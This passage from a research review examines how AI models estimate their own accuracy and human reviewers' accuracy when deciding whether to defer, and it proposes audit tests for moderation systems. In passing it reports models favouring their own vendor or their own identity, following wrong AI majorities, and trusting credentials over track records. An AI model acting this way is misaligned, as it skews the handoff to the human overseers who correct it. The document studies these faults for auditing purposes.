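Akimitsu also tested directly how well models recognise difficulty, by asking them to rate each economics problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings had a correlation of only −0.185 with accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect match. Models were right on 67% of the quarter of problems they rated easiest, 68% of the next quarter, 59% of the third and 38% of the hardest. The ratings picked out the hardest problems but did little to separate the rest. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most, by about 18 points, on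 the problems that models had rated easiest. It also made them rate problems as very slightly easier on average, though that difference could be chance. A system that escalates only what it rates as difficult would miss many of these errors.

### Easy questions, newer models and people

Because of the hard-easy effect, whether a study finds overconfidence depends partly on how hard its questions are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) included an easy quiz about reading charts. Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol both got 97% right, Fable 5 with 89% confidence and GPT-5.6-sol with 98%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also 98% confident but got only 84% right. In a harder test, models had to find answers in a large folder of financial documents. On questions that took five linked look-ups, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez reports that the models stated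 the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The exact accuracies are less certain because an audit found that several conclusions depended on the automatic grader.

Models also differ in calibration on the same questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released at around the same time, was badly overconfident and scored 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so overconfidence doesn't explain the whole gap. A builder can't assume that a new model is overconfident, or that it has the same bias as an earlier model from the same company.

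People can be much better calibrated than models of similar accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 reasoning questions from Wikipedia facts and gave online participants ten questions each from a subset of 2,000.

| Who answered | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% |
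| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were nearly as accurate as the people, so the questions were about equally hard for them. But GPT-4o overestimated its accuracy by 30 points and Llama 3.1 by 23, while the people overestimated theirs by 4. All five models are now old, and current models may not show the same gap.

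Most of the gap between people and GPT-4o comes from answers given with less than 100% confidence. At 100% confidence, people were right 81% of the time and GPT-4o 80% of the time. At 90% confidence, according to trend lines fitted by Sun and colleagues, people were right about 76% of the time and GPT-4o about 54%, little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o used only the top of the scale, so a drop from 100% to 90% signalled serious doubt. If it deferred only when its confidence fell below 85%, nearly all of its doubtful answers would still get through.

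### Whether the estimate is about the model itself

A model could judge a question to be hard because such questions are hard for AI systems in general, without having any information about its own abilities. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The models predicted their own behaviour on nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.04 when they were given only a description of the situation, and rose to 0.24 when they were shown the exact questions. Their answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

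Most of the nine tests measure conduct, such as lying or breaking a policy, rather than accuracy, but one measures how often a model is right in different exam subjects. A model's results on that test had a correlation of 0.43 with its predictions about itself, 0.40 with its predictions about AI agents in general, and 0.83 with the average of other models' actual results. The subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so a model had little chance to show self-knowledge on this test.

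Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's internal activity predicts its accuracy better than another model's activity does. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, some using that model's activity as it read the question and others using a different model's. Overall, the two kinds of classifier generally did equally well, because two models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of the questions. When only one of the two models was right, a model's own activity was the better predictor by about 5% on factual questions but had no advantage in mathematics.

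The three main models in that study were small and are now old, but the method is a useful check. If a second model can predict the first model's errors as well as the first model can, the first model's confidence reflects how hard the case is for AI systems generally. That confidence can still be a good estimate of m when the systems fail on the same cases. It is least reliable where the model has a weakness that others don't share, such as a dialect that was missing from its training data but present in theirs. For those cases, a builder needs records of that model's past performance.

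## Measuring how well the model judges the human's accuracy

The comparative rule also requires h, the probability that the human is right on a given case. A system's estimate of h can be badly wrong even when its figure for the reviewer's average accuracy is exact. Suppose, in the example of 1,000 posts, the model has correct estimates of its own accuracy in each band but uses the reviewer's average, 88.4%, as h for every post. At R = 20, it keeps the easy and middling posts and sends the 100 hard ones to the reviewer. It estimates that the reviewer is 28 points more accurate than itself on those posts, but the reviewer is actually 10 points less accurate. Sending them for review therefore produces 10 fewer right answers and raises the total cost from 2,000 to 2,300.

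An auditor has to test whether the model can predict which cases people find hard. A second test measures how a description of the person affects the model's estimate of that person's accuracy, since a word such as "expert" may change the estimate more than the person's record does.

### Which cases people find hard

Exams suit the first test because many people have answered each question, and their results show how hard they found it. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to estimate the difficulty of about 4,200 questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each prompt included the right answer, so the model did not have to solve the question first. Li and colleagues compared each model's difficulty ranking with the ranking from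 students' results using *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Exam | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

In all five pairs of sibling models that differed in size, the larger one did better on average, but the benefit of size was limited. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 across the four exams, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The more capable models agreed more closely with one another than with students, which limits how much a builder can gain by asking several models. Averaging the best models' estimates raised the correlation on SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the medical exam each added model made the result worse.

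Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found that models were similarly weak at ranking 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, by difficulty. The best of the ten models' estimates had a correlation of 0.37 with measured difficulty. All ten also underestimated the difficulty, by about 3 points on a 10-point scale for OpenAI's o3, 1.8 for GPT-4o and roughly 1 for most of the others. Some of that gap may come from a mismatch in scales, because Brant and colleagues built theirs by stretching the exam's own measure of difficulty, and the prompts gave little guidance on it.

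These two faults have different effects on deferral. A model that thinks every case is easier for people than it is will overestimate h and hand over too much. A builder can correct this by subtracting a constant. No constant can repair a wrong order, which sends people the wrong cases. In mathematics, for example, Brazilian students did better on questions with diagrams, tables or other visual material, while the models rated those questions about as hard as the rest. (The models saw only written descriptions of the pictures, which may have hidden whatever made them helpful.)

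Newer models do better on these tests. The most recent, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5's estimates had a rank correlation with observed difficulty of 0.44 on the US medical licensing exam and 0.49 on the exam for physician assistants. GPT-5's correlation on the licensing exam was 0.36, but on a different selection of questions, so the comparison is only approximate. Giving the models a written guide to judging difficulty did not consistently improve their estimates.

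To run this test on a moderation system, an auditor needs posts that several reviewers have judged, along with correct answers from a source outside that group. The auditor asks the model what share of the reviewers would decide each post correctly, then checks these estimates for calibration and discrimination, as for m. The estimates should also have a smaller error than simply predicting the reviewers' average accuracy for every post. On the Brazilian exam, predicting the average difficulty for every question would have had a typical error of 1.19 points, compared with 1.40 or more for each of the ten models, though such a forecast is useless for choosing between cases.

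The questions should also specify who the reviewers will be, because students taking an exam don't represent trained moderators well. Specifying this may not be enough. When Brant and colleagues told four models which country the students came from, the models' estimates changed little and inconsistently.

### The curse of knowledge

A common explanation for these errors is the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of judging how something looks to people who don't know it. Li and colleagues found that 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students were solved by over 90% of the models. When a model answers such a question easily, its own performance is no guide to how much people struggle with it. Telling models to answer as a weak student barely helped, since their accuracy typically changed by less than 1 percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical exam, for example,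 fell from 94.6% to 93.9%.

The gap probably widens as models improve. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments for each puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B, a fairly weak open model, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right, so puzzles that were hard for people tended to be hard for it too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three judgments got wrong, so a model this strong has few failures of its own from which to infer where people fail.

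One result from the exams fits this explanation less well. If models simply projected their own difficulties onto students, they would rate the questions they get wrong as harder. Their ratings barely distinguished those questions from the ones they got right, with an average AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues interpret this as a lack of self-knowledge, but it is weak evidence for that because the models were rating difficulty for students and had the answer in the prompt. It suggests instead that the estimates rest on something other than the models' own difficulties, perhaps on features of the text such as length or technical vocabulary.

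Role-play tests more directly whether models can set knowledge aside. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes in which a character could not perceive some fact, and paired each with a copy in which only that fact differed, to measure how often a model would guess it. Eleven open-weight models had characters use speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they could not hear 72 points more often. Most of the models used the hidden fact even though they could correctly state what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely did this, but changing both the scene's layout and the character's description raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points. The effect disappeared when Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe.

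More detail about the person can also help. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight model configurations imitate 536 middle-school students on 15 fraction problems. Without any description of the students, the simulated students were too accurate and too similar to one another. They then told the models which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each simulated student had mastered. In the best case, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning turned on, the rank correlation between the problems' simulated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86. It reached 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real students.

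Moderation may not divide into skills as neatly as fractions do, but a builder could still try applying these results by stating in the prompt which languages the reviewer reads, whether the reviewer sees the whole thread or only one post, and how long each decision may take. "An experienced moderator" includes none of these details, so the model may fill them in with whatever it associates with the title.

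### Stated and revealed trust

A model's *stated trust* in a source is the trust it reports when asked, and its *revealed trust* is the trust its choices imply. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) measured both in eight models from 2024. For stated trust, the models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music, with no information about how well either performed. Every model rated the expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

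To test revealed trust, the models had to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. Each prompt showed ten past predictions from each, with the outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert was the better predictor in half the trials. A model that followed the records would have bet on each equally often. Instead, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. When Bo and colleagues relabelled the two "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B", the models as a group showed no preference, so the original labels probably caused the preference for the algorithm.

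Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report the bets as regression coefficients. Converted into probabilities for a typical task, these give the chance that a model bets on the better predictor:

| Models | Expert is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
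| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 backed the algorithm in most trials where the expert was better. The newer models mostly backed whichever had the better record, and their remaining preference for the algorithm falls just short of statistical significance. Stated trust also changed, with five of the six newer models rating the expert and the algorithm almost equally on average and GPT-5 rating the algorithm higher. All six, however, gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would explain. A builder who relied on the 2024 results would expect a current model to overstate its trust in people, but it may now slightly understate it.

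### The same answer under different labels

Other experiments hold an answer fixed and change only its supposed source. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested four models this way in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, using 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, which covered reading, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. With each question, they told the model that a group of up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had endorsed it.

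| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same effect as nine language models. On their own, the tested models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong. A group of friends or other models raised that error rate by only about 5 points, while experts raised it by about 25. For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure how far the probabilities of "yes" and "no" moved on those questions. When the group was wrong, nine experts typically multiplied the odds in favour of the group's answer by about 2,900, nine language models by about 40 and nine friends by about 10.

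In a second experiment, the models were shown opposite answers from one person and one other language model. They seldom changed their own answer, but when they did, they switched to a human expert's answer 91% of the time on reading questions, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgement. When the person was a friend instead of an expert, the figures fell to 40%, 38% and 28%, so most of the changes were to the other language model's answer.

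Following the experts was harmful in this experiment only because the experimenters made them wrong half the time. Nine real experts who agree on a factual question are usually right, and the prompts gave the models no reason to doubt the experts they described. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy the models attribute to a title. It cannot show whether they overestimate the accuracy of any particular group of people.

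*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found the opposite tendency when the people had no special expertise. Twelve open-weight models answered questions from nine sets, including line-length comparisons, science questions and logic puzzles, after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The models dropped their own answer for the peers' answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled "AI assistant" and 11.8% when they were labelled "human participant". Only the increase for AI peers was statistically significant.

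These prompts also told the model that it was an AI assistant, so the AI peers belonged to its own group. Even arbitrary group labels affected how often models followed a wrong majority. Models assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.4% of the time and one from "Group Green" 4.2% of the time. By that comparison, human peers kept much of their influence despite being outsiders. Credentials had a larger effect than whether the peers were AI or human. When the model had no group of its own, describing the majority as "safety-aligned" raised the rate to 19.6%, and describing it as lacking that credential lowered the rate to 6.2%.

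When one peer from the other group gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time on average across three kinds of grouping, compared with 16.7% without the dissenter. The effect was smallest when the groups were AI and human, but it suggests that one person correcting several agents could make them more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate at which they followed a wrong majority of unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of group labels, including the AI and human labels.

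Labelling an answer as the model's own can also raise the model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented each of the four options in multiple-choice questions as an answer from either the assistant or the user, and asked for the model's confidence in it. The four figures for a question should add up to 100%, but they added up to roughly 135–243% when the answers were attributed to the user and 198–315% when they were attributed to the assistant. A system with this bias will favour its own verdict over a reviewer's even if it judges the reviewer's accuracy correctly.

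### When the partner has a record

The best current models do well when they have a record of the partner's reliability. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or take over. The rules give the partner's chance of success, how that chance may change and what each action costs, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. Among seven models, the share of decisions that matched the best choice ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

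They also wrote 36 pairs of histories. The two histories in each pair had the same earlier actions but differed in the partner's results or the rules behind them. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its action in those 31 pairs and kept it in the other five, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 86% of the 36 pairs. In one pair, the best choice was the cheapest contract after the partner succeeded and a performance contract after the partner failed. Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. It was right to be more cautious after the failure, but it was too cautious in both cases.

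A system's choices also determine what evidence it gets about the human's accuracy. In 15 of the scenarios, the best first move was slightly worse in the short term but revealed how reliable the partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol made that move every time, while Sonnet 5 chose the better short-term option in 14 of the 15. Similarly, a moderation system that never sends posts in some dialect to its reviewers collects no evidence of how well the reviewers would judge those posts, so a low estimate of h can persist indefinitely. Sending a small random sample of such posts for review would prevent this.

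### Reconciling the results

| Experiment | Human | Alternative | Trust measured | Record shown | Greater weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Expert | Algorithm | Stated | None | Expert in 2024; about equal in 2026 |
| Bets | Expert | Algorithm | Revealed | Ten cases each | Algorithm in 2024; usually the better predictor in 2026 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Expert | Language models | Revealed | None | Expert |
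| Yes-or-no questions | Friend | Language models | Revealed | None | About equal, or the language model |
| Wrong majorities | Participant | AI assistants | Revealed | None | AI assistants |

The last three rows are more consistent than they look. Models gave extra weight to people described as experts but not to people described as friends or participants, so the label mattered more than being human. In the role-play tests by Xu and colleagues, the word "expert" also raised models' stated confidence.

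The difference between stated and revealed trust explains less, because answers to yes-or-no questions are choices, just like bets, yet they favoured the expert. The bets also came with a record, which the models of 2024 were poor at reading. The alternative to the expert also had a different name. Bo and colleagues found that models rated an "expert algorithm" above a plain "algorithm" and an "LLM agent" below it, so an expert may compare more favourably with other language models than with an algorithm.

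One of their experiments used ratings without a record and the other used bets with one, so the difference in results could come from either the form of the question or the record. Separating the two effects would also require ratings with a record and bets without one. None of the experiments compared every combination of label, record and form of question, and they used different models, so an auditor has to run that comparison on the system being audited.

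### A label-swap test

The test needs a few hundred past cases with known right answers, and the model's unaided answer and confidence on each. It then has three steps:

1. Hold the advice fixed and swap the label. The model sees a verdict that contradicts its own answer, in identical words, from "a trained reviewer", "a member of the public", "another AI model" or "Source A". The verdict should be right in half the cases, and each trial should start in a new conversation.
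2. Keep the label and vary the track record. The prompt lists 20 of the source's past verdicts with the outcomes, of which 10 are right in one version and 18 in another. Individual cases are better than a percentage here, as models can respond only weakly to an expert's stated accuracy.
3. Combine every label with every record, and ask for the model's estimate of the source's accuracy as well as its final answer. This measures stated and revealed trust on the same evidence.

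The prompt should otherwise match the one the system uses in operation, including its layout and whether the model reasons first, since both changed the results above. Suppose a moderation model accepts the contradicting verdict this often:

| Label | 10 of 20 right | 18 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewer | 50% | 64% |
| Another AI model | 24% | 40% |

Changing the label shifts the model's deference by 26 points in the first column and 24 in the second, an average of 25. Changing the record shifts it by 14 and 16, an average of 15. The label therefore affects deference more than the difference between a source that is no better than chance and one that is right 90% of the time, so this model would keep deferring to a reviewer whose record gave it good reason to stop.

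On yes-or-no questions, the same data give an estimate of h. Suppose the model is 80% sure that a post is harmless and a reviewer calls it abusive. If the reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds of post and makes errors independently of the model's, the model should change its answer only if it thinks the reviewer is right more than 80% of the time. An auditor can sort the cases by the model's initial confidence and find the level above which it stops giving way. That level is the h implied by its behaviour, and the auditor can compare it with the model's stated estimate and with the reviewer's real accuracy. If the model's confidence runs too high, the implied h will be too high as well, so the auditor should correct the confidence figures first. (Whether the reviewer's verdicts actually improve the results is a separate measurement.)

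A label should affect the model's estimate of a person's accuracy when the model knows nothing else about them, and matter less as their record grows. Suppose a builder counts the label "trained reviewer" as ten past cases with nine right, and "volunteer" as ten with seven right. The estimates start at 90% and 70%. If each person then gets eight of ten real cases right, the estimates become 17 out of 20, or 85%, and 15 out of 20, or 75%. After 100 real cases with 80 right, they are about 81% and 79%. An auditor can repeat the second step with records of 10, 20 and 100 cases to see whether the gap between labels shrinks at a similar rate. If it is still near 20 points after 100 cases, the model is judging people by their labels.

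## Testing whether the model ranks itself correctly as tasks get harder

Equal errors in m and h don't affect deferral under the comparative rule, because the gap between m and h stays correct. Deferral goes wrong when the errors differ. Moore and Healy explain why people make different errors when judging themselves and others, and why the difference changes direction as tasks get harder.

### Why difficulty distorts the ranking

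Someone who has just taken a quiz has an imperfect idea of her own score and a worse idea of anyone else's. Before the quiz, she expected everyone, including herself, to get a typical score. The less she learns about a score, the closer her estimate stays to that expectation. After an easy quiz, she underestimates her own score, underestimates other people's by more, and concludes that she beat them. A hard quiz leads her to overestimate her own score and other people's even more, so she concludes that she did worse.

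Moore and Healy put this in mathematical form. A person's score is S + L, where S is how easy the quiz is for everyone and L is her own luck or skill. Her impression of her score adds some noise, E. Write v for the variance of each part, and suppose all three are independent and normally distributed. Her best estimate of her own score then gives her earlier expectation a weight of

v(E) / (v(S) + v(L) + v(E))

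and gives the remaining weight to her impression. For another person's score, the weight on the earlier expectation is

(v(L) + v(E)) / (v(S) + v(L) + v(E))

This is larger because part of her impression comes from her own luck or skill, which is no guide to how anyone else did. (Moore and Healy print the second fraction as the weight for one's own score. That must be a slip, because it would keep her estimate away from her true score even with no noise at all, and they state elsewhere that it would not.)

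In their experiment, participants took 18 quizzes each, six at each of three difficulty levels, and estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Before seeing a quiz, they expected both scores to be 5.36 out of 10. After taking it, they changed their estimates of their own score by 3.4 points on average and of the other person's by 2.6. They overplaced themselves by 0.48 points on easy quizzes and underplaced themselves by 1.36 on hard ones, even though they overestimated their own scores on the hard quizzes. On medium quizzes, both errors were close to zero. Participants saw the true scores after every round, but neither error shrank steadily over the 18 rounds.

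The same mechanism would cause problems in the example of 1,000 posts. Suppose the moderation model starts by assuming that it and the reviewer are each 85% accurate. In each band, its estimate of its own accuracy moves halfway from 85% to the true figure, and its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy moves one fifth of the way.

| Posts | Model's estimate of itself | Model's estimate of the reviewer | Reviewer's estimated lead | Reviewer's true lead |
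|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.5% | 87.8% | −2.7 points | +3 points |
| Middling | 86.5% | 84.0% | −2.5 points | −8 points |
| Hard | 72.5% | 78.0% | +5.5 points | −10 points |

If reviews cost nothing, the model defers the hard posts, which the reviewer judges worse than it does, and keeps the easy ones, which the reviewer judges better. It gets 890 posts right, but would get 900 if it never deferred. At R = 20, it still defers the hard posts because it estimates that the reviewer leads by 5.5 points on them, just above the 5 points that justify a review.

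The usual checks would miss this fault. Over all 1,000 posts, the model's estimates average 87.5% for itself and 85.7% for the reviewer, a lead of 1.8 points. Its actual lead is 1.6 points, so an auditor who looked only at the averages would find the ranking almost perfect.

Calibrating the model's confidence would not help either. Suppose a builder corrects the model's estimates of its own accuracy to exactly 96%, 88% and 60%, which removes a 12.5-point overestimate on hard posts. If the model's estimates of the reviewer's accuracy don't change, it makes the same decisions as before. It still wrongly defers to the reviewer on hard posts, and with more confidence, because the reviewer's estimated lead there grows from 5.5 points to 18.

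A little algebra shows where the error comes from. Let p be the starting expectation, s the fraction of the way that the model's estimate of itself moves towards the truth, and o the same fraction for its estimate of the other party. The reviewer's estimated lead is then

o × (h − m) − (s − o) × (m − p)

The first term is the reviewer's true lead, shrunk. The second depends only on how the model's own accuracy compares with its starting expectation, and the reviewer does not come into it. On the hard posts, the first term is −2 points and the second adds 7.5. If the model knew equally much about both parties, s and o would be equal, the second term would vanish, and the order would always come out right, though the gap would look too small. If it knew more about the reviewer than about itself, the distortion would run the other way. With the two fractions swapped, the reviewer's estimated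 leads become +4.8, −3.1 and −12.5 points, which is the right order in every band. (That is partly luck. In this example the reviewer really does fall behind as posts get harder, so the reversed distortion points towards the truth.)

### Whether models know themselves better than they know people

People know more about their own performance than about a stranger's, but it is less clear that language models do. *Strangers to Themselves* found that other models' results tracked a model's accuracy across exam subjects much more closely than its own predictions did. Similarly, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, to predict which exam questions each of them would get right, and neither was better at predicting itself. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, apparently because it knew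 more of the right answers.

Other results suggest that models have some self-knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even though the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that a model's record of past attempts carries information about which questions are hard for that model, and that another model's record does not. Developers can use such a record without settling whether models can introspect.

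These experiments compare a model's knowledge of itself with models' knowledge of each other, but deferral depends on how its self-knowledge compares with its knowledge of people. Models' knowledge of people is often weak. For example, they do poorly at ranking exam questions by how hard students find them. Moore and Healy's pattern is therefore plausible in models, but a builder can't assume it. A system given a detailed record of its reviewers and none of its own results might well show the opposite.

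### What the existing experiments measure

Xu and colleagues came closest to repeating the quiz experiment with models. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions at high-school, college and expert level, ten at a time, and asked how many of the ten each model could answer. They then asked again in the role-play tests described earlier. The models' confidence rose when they played an expert and fell when they played a layman, while their accuracy stayed much the same. When playing a randomly chosen person, Llama and GPT-4o were less overconfident than when answering as themselves, while Claude's estimates were roughly balanced between overconfidence and underconfidence.

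The experiment varied difficulty, but no experts or laymen took part. The "others" were the same model playing those roles. Suppose a model gets 40% of the expert physics questions right in every role and expects a layman to get 25%. The scoring counts the 15-point difference as an error, although a real layman guessing among four options would get about 25%. Xu and colleagues also subtract in the opposite order from Moore and Healy, so when they report "overplacement" towards experts, the model has ranked itself too low against experts by Moore and Healy's definition.

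*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a guessing game instead. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone else picks at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else has worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, where perfectly rational players end up. Kim told 28 models that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves.

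Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly higher against humans than against AIs. The median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as most rational, other AIs next and humans last. The difference between the top two ranks is small, with an average guess of 5.4 against other AIs and 3.7 against AIs like themselves.

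A model that expects people to play this game poorly may be right. Kim cites typical human guesses of around 22 to 33, and two-thirds of that is roughly 15 to 22, so 20 is a good guess against people. A model that assumed people were perfectly rational would guess 0 and usually lose. Kim did not test a human group or vary the difficulty. The guess also measures what a model expects its opponents to do, not how it ranks its own accuracy against theirs.

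Debates offer a cleaner test because only one side can win, so the two sides' true chances must average 50%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models and asked each debater to bet privately, from 0 to 100, on its chance of winning. The opening bets averaged 72.9% and the closing bets 83.3%, and in 37 debates both sides' closing bets were above 75%. When models debated exact copies of themselves, their bets averaged 64.1% at the start and 75.2% at the end. When the prompt also stated that their chance was exactly 50%, their bets averaged 50.0% at the start but still rose to 57.1% by the end.

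The models faced real opponents, so they did overplace themselves against other models, unless some treated the figure as a stake rather than a probability, since the prompt encouraged them to think of it as a dollar amount. Prasad and Nguyen did not vary difficulty or include human opponents, but they cite an earlier study in which college debaters put their chances at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' estimates. Moore and Healy's account could explain the models' bets if models find it easy to write a persuasive speech and underestimate how well the other side will do it. Testing that would require motions of different difficulty.

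The phrase "relative confidence" can also mislead an auditor looking for evidence of how a model ranks itself against others. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. (The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of less competent people to overestimate themselves more.) To measure relative confidence, the study had a model look at two questions and pick the one it was more confident of answering. This compares the model's confidence on, for example, a COBOL question and a Python question, but doesn't compare the model with anyone else.

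The tasks varied in difficulty, and models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python or JavaScript. The results need caution even as evidence of overestimation, because the tables correlate accuracy with the difference between two kinds of confidence rather than with confidence minus accuracy. They also report identical correlations and significance levels for 37 languages and for six models, although six models could not produce a result that significant.

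Two studies of models working together measured each partner's actual ability. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models discussed questions for four rounds and then voted. In one version, a prompt named the member with the most expertise on each question. The last column gives the score a team would get if it followed a member with the right answer whenever there was one.

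| Question set | Expert not named | Expert named | Always following the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fail mainly because they don't use the expert they have, not because they can't identify it. Their survival exercises, in which teams ranked items such as a heating unit by usefulness after a disaster, support this, because naming the expert made little difference. But on the GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500 question sets, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the last column, so part of the problem there was working out who was best. Each set had only 100 questions, so chance may have affected these results.

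The sets differ greatly in difficulty, but they also differ in subject and in which models made up the team. Nobody asked the members to rank themselves. A member that ignores the expert may overrate itself, or it may be seeking a compromise among everyone's views.

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 models hand parts of a long task to one another, after measuring how often each succeeded at each kind of work. Given only a list of names, the models chose the partner with the best record on the relevant skill in 14.2% of handovers. That rose to 29.5% when they could look up the partners' measured records as they worked, and to 20.8% when the prompt also contained a description drawn from those records. A profile based on vendors' documents and public leaderboards led to the best choice in only 7.5% of handovers, worse than names alone. This gives builders a reason to supply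 measured results instead of such profiles.

The models also chose partners from their own vendor 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as expected by chance. Gao and colleagues did not adjust this figure for how good those partners were, so some of the preference may be justified. But models can favour options linked to themselves even without evidence of competence. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models usually preferred the option linked to their own identity, and when a prompt gave them a rival's identity, they consistently preferred the option linked to the rival.

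| Experiment | Compared with | Comparison group measured | Difficulty varied | Estimates of both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human quizzes | Another participant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personas | Imagined people | No | Yes | Only through role-play |
| Guessing game | Humans and AI models | No humans | No | No |
| Debates | Another model | Yes | No | Chance of winning only |
| Programming languages | Nobody | No | Yes | Own confidence only |
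| Team discussions | Other models | Yes | Only between question sets | No |
| Handing over subtasks | Other models | Yes | Only between task sets | No |

Only the study in the first row has every element of the test, and its participants were all people. Sun and colleagues gave people and models questions from the same set, but each estimated only its own accuracy. Li and colleagues checked models' estimates of difficulty against real students' results, but did not ask the models how likely they were to answer correctly. Michael and colleagues call for later work to separate the forms of overconfidence. No published study appears to have checked a model's ranking of itself against measured human performance on the same items across levels of difficulty.

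### A sound test

An auditor can run the missing study on a particular system using past cases whose correct answers come from a source independent of both the system and its human overseers.

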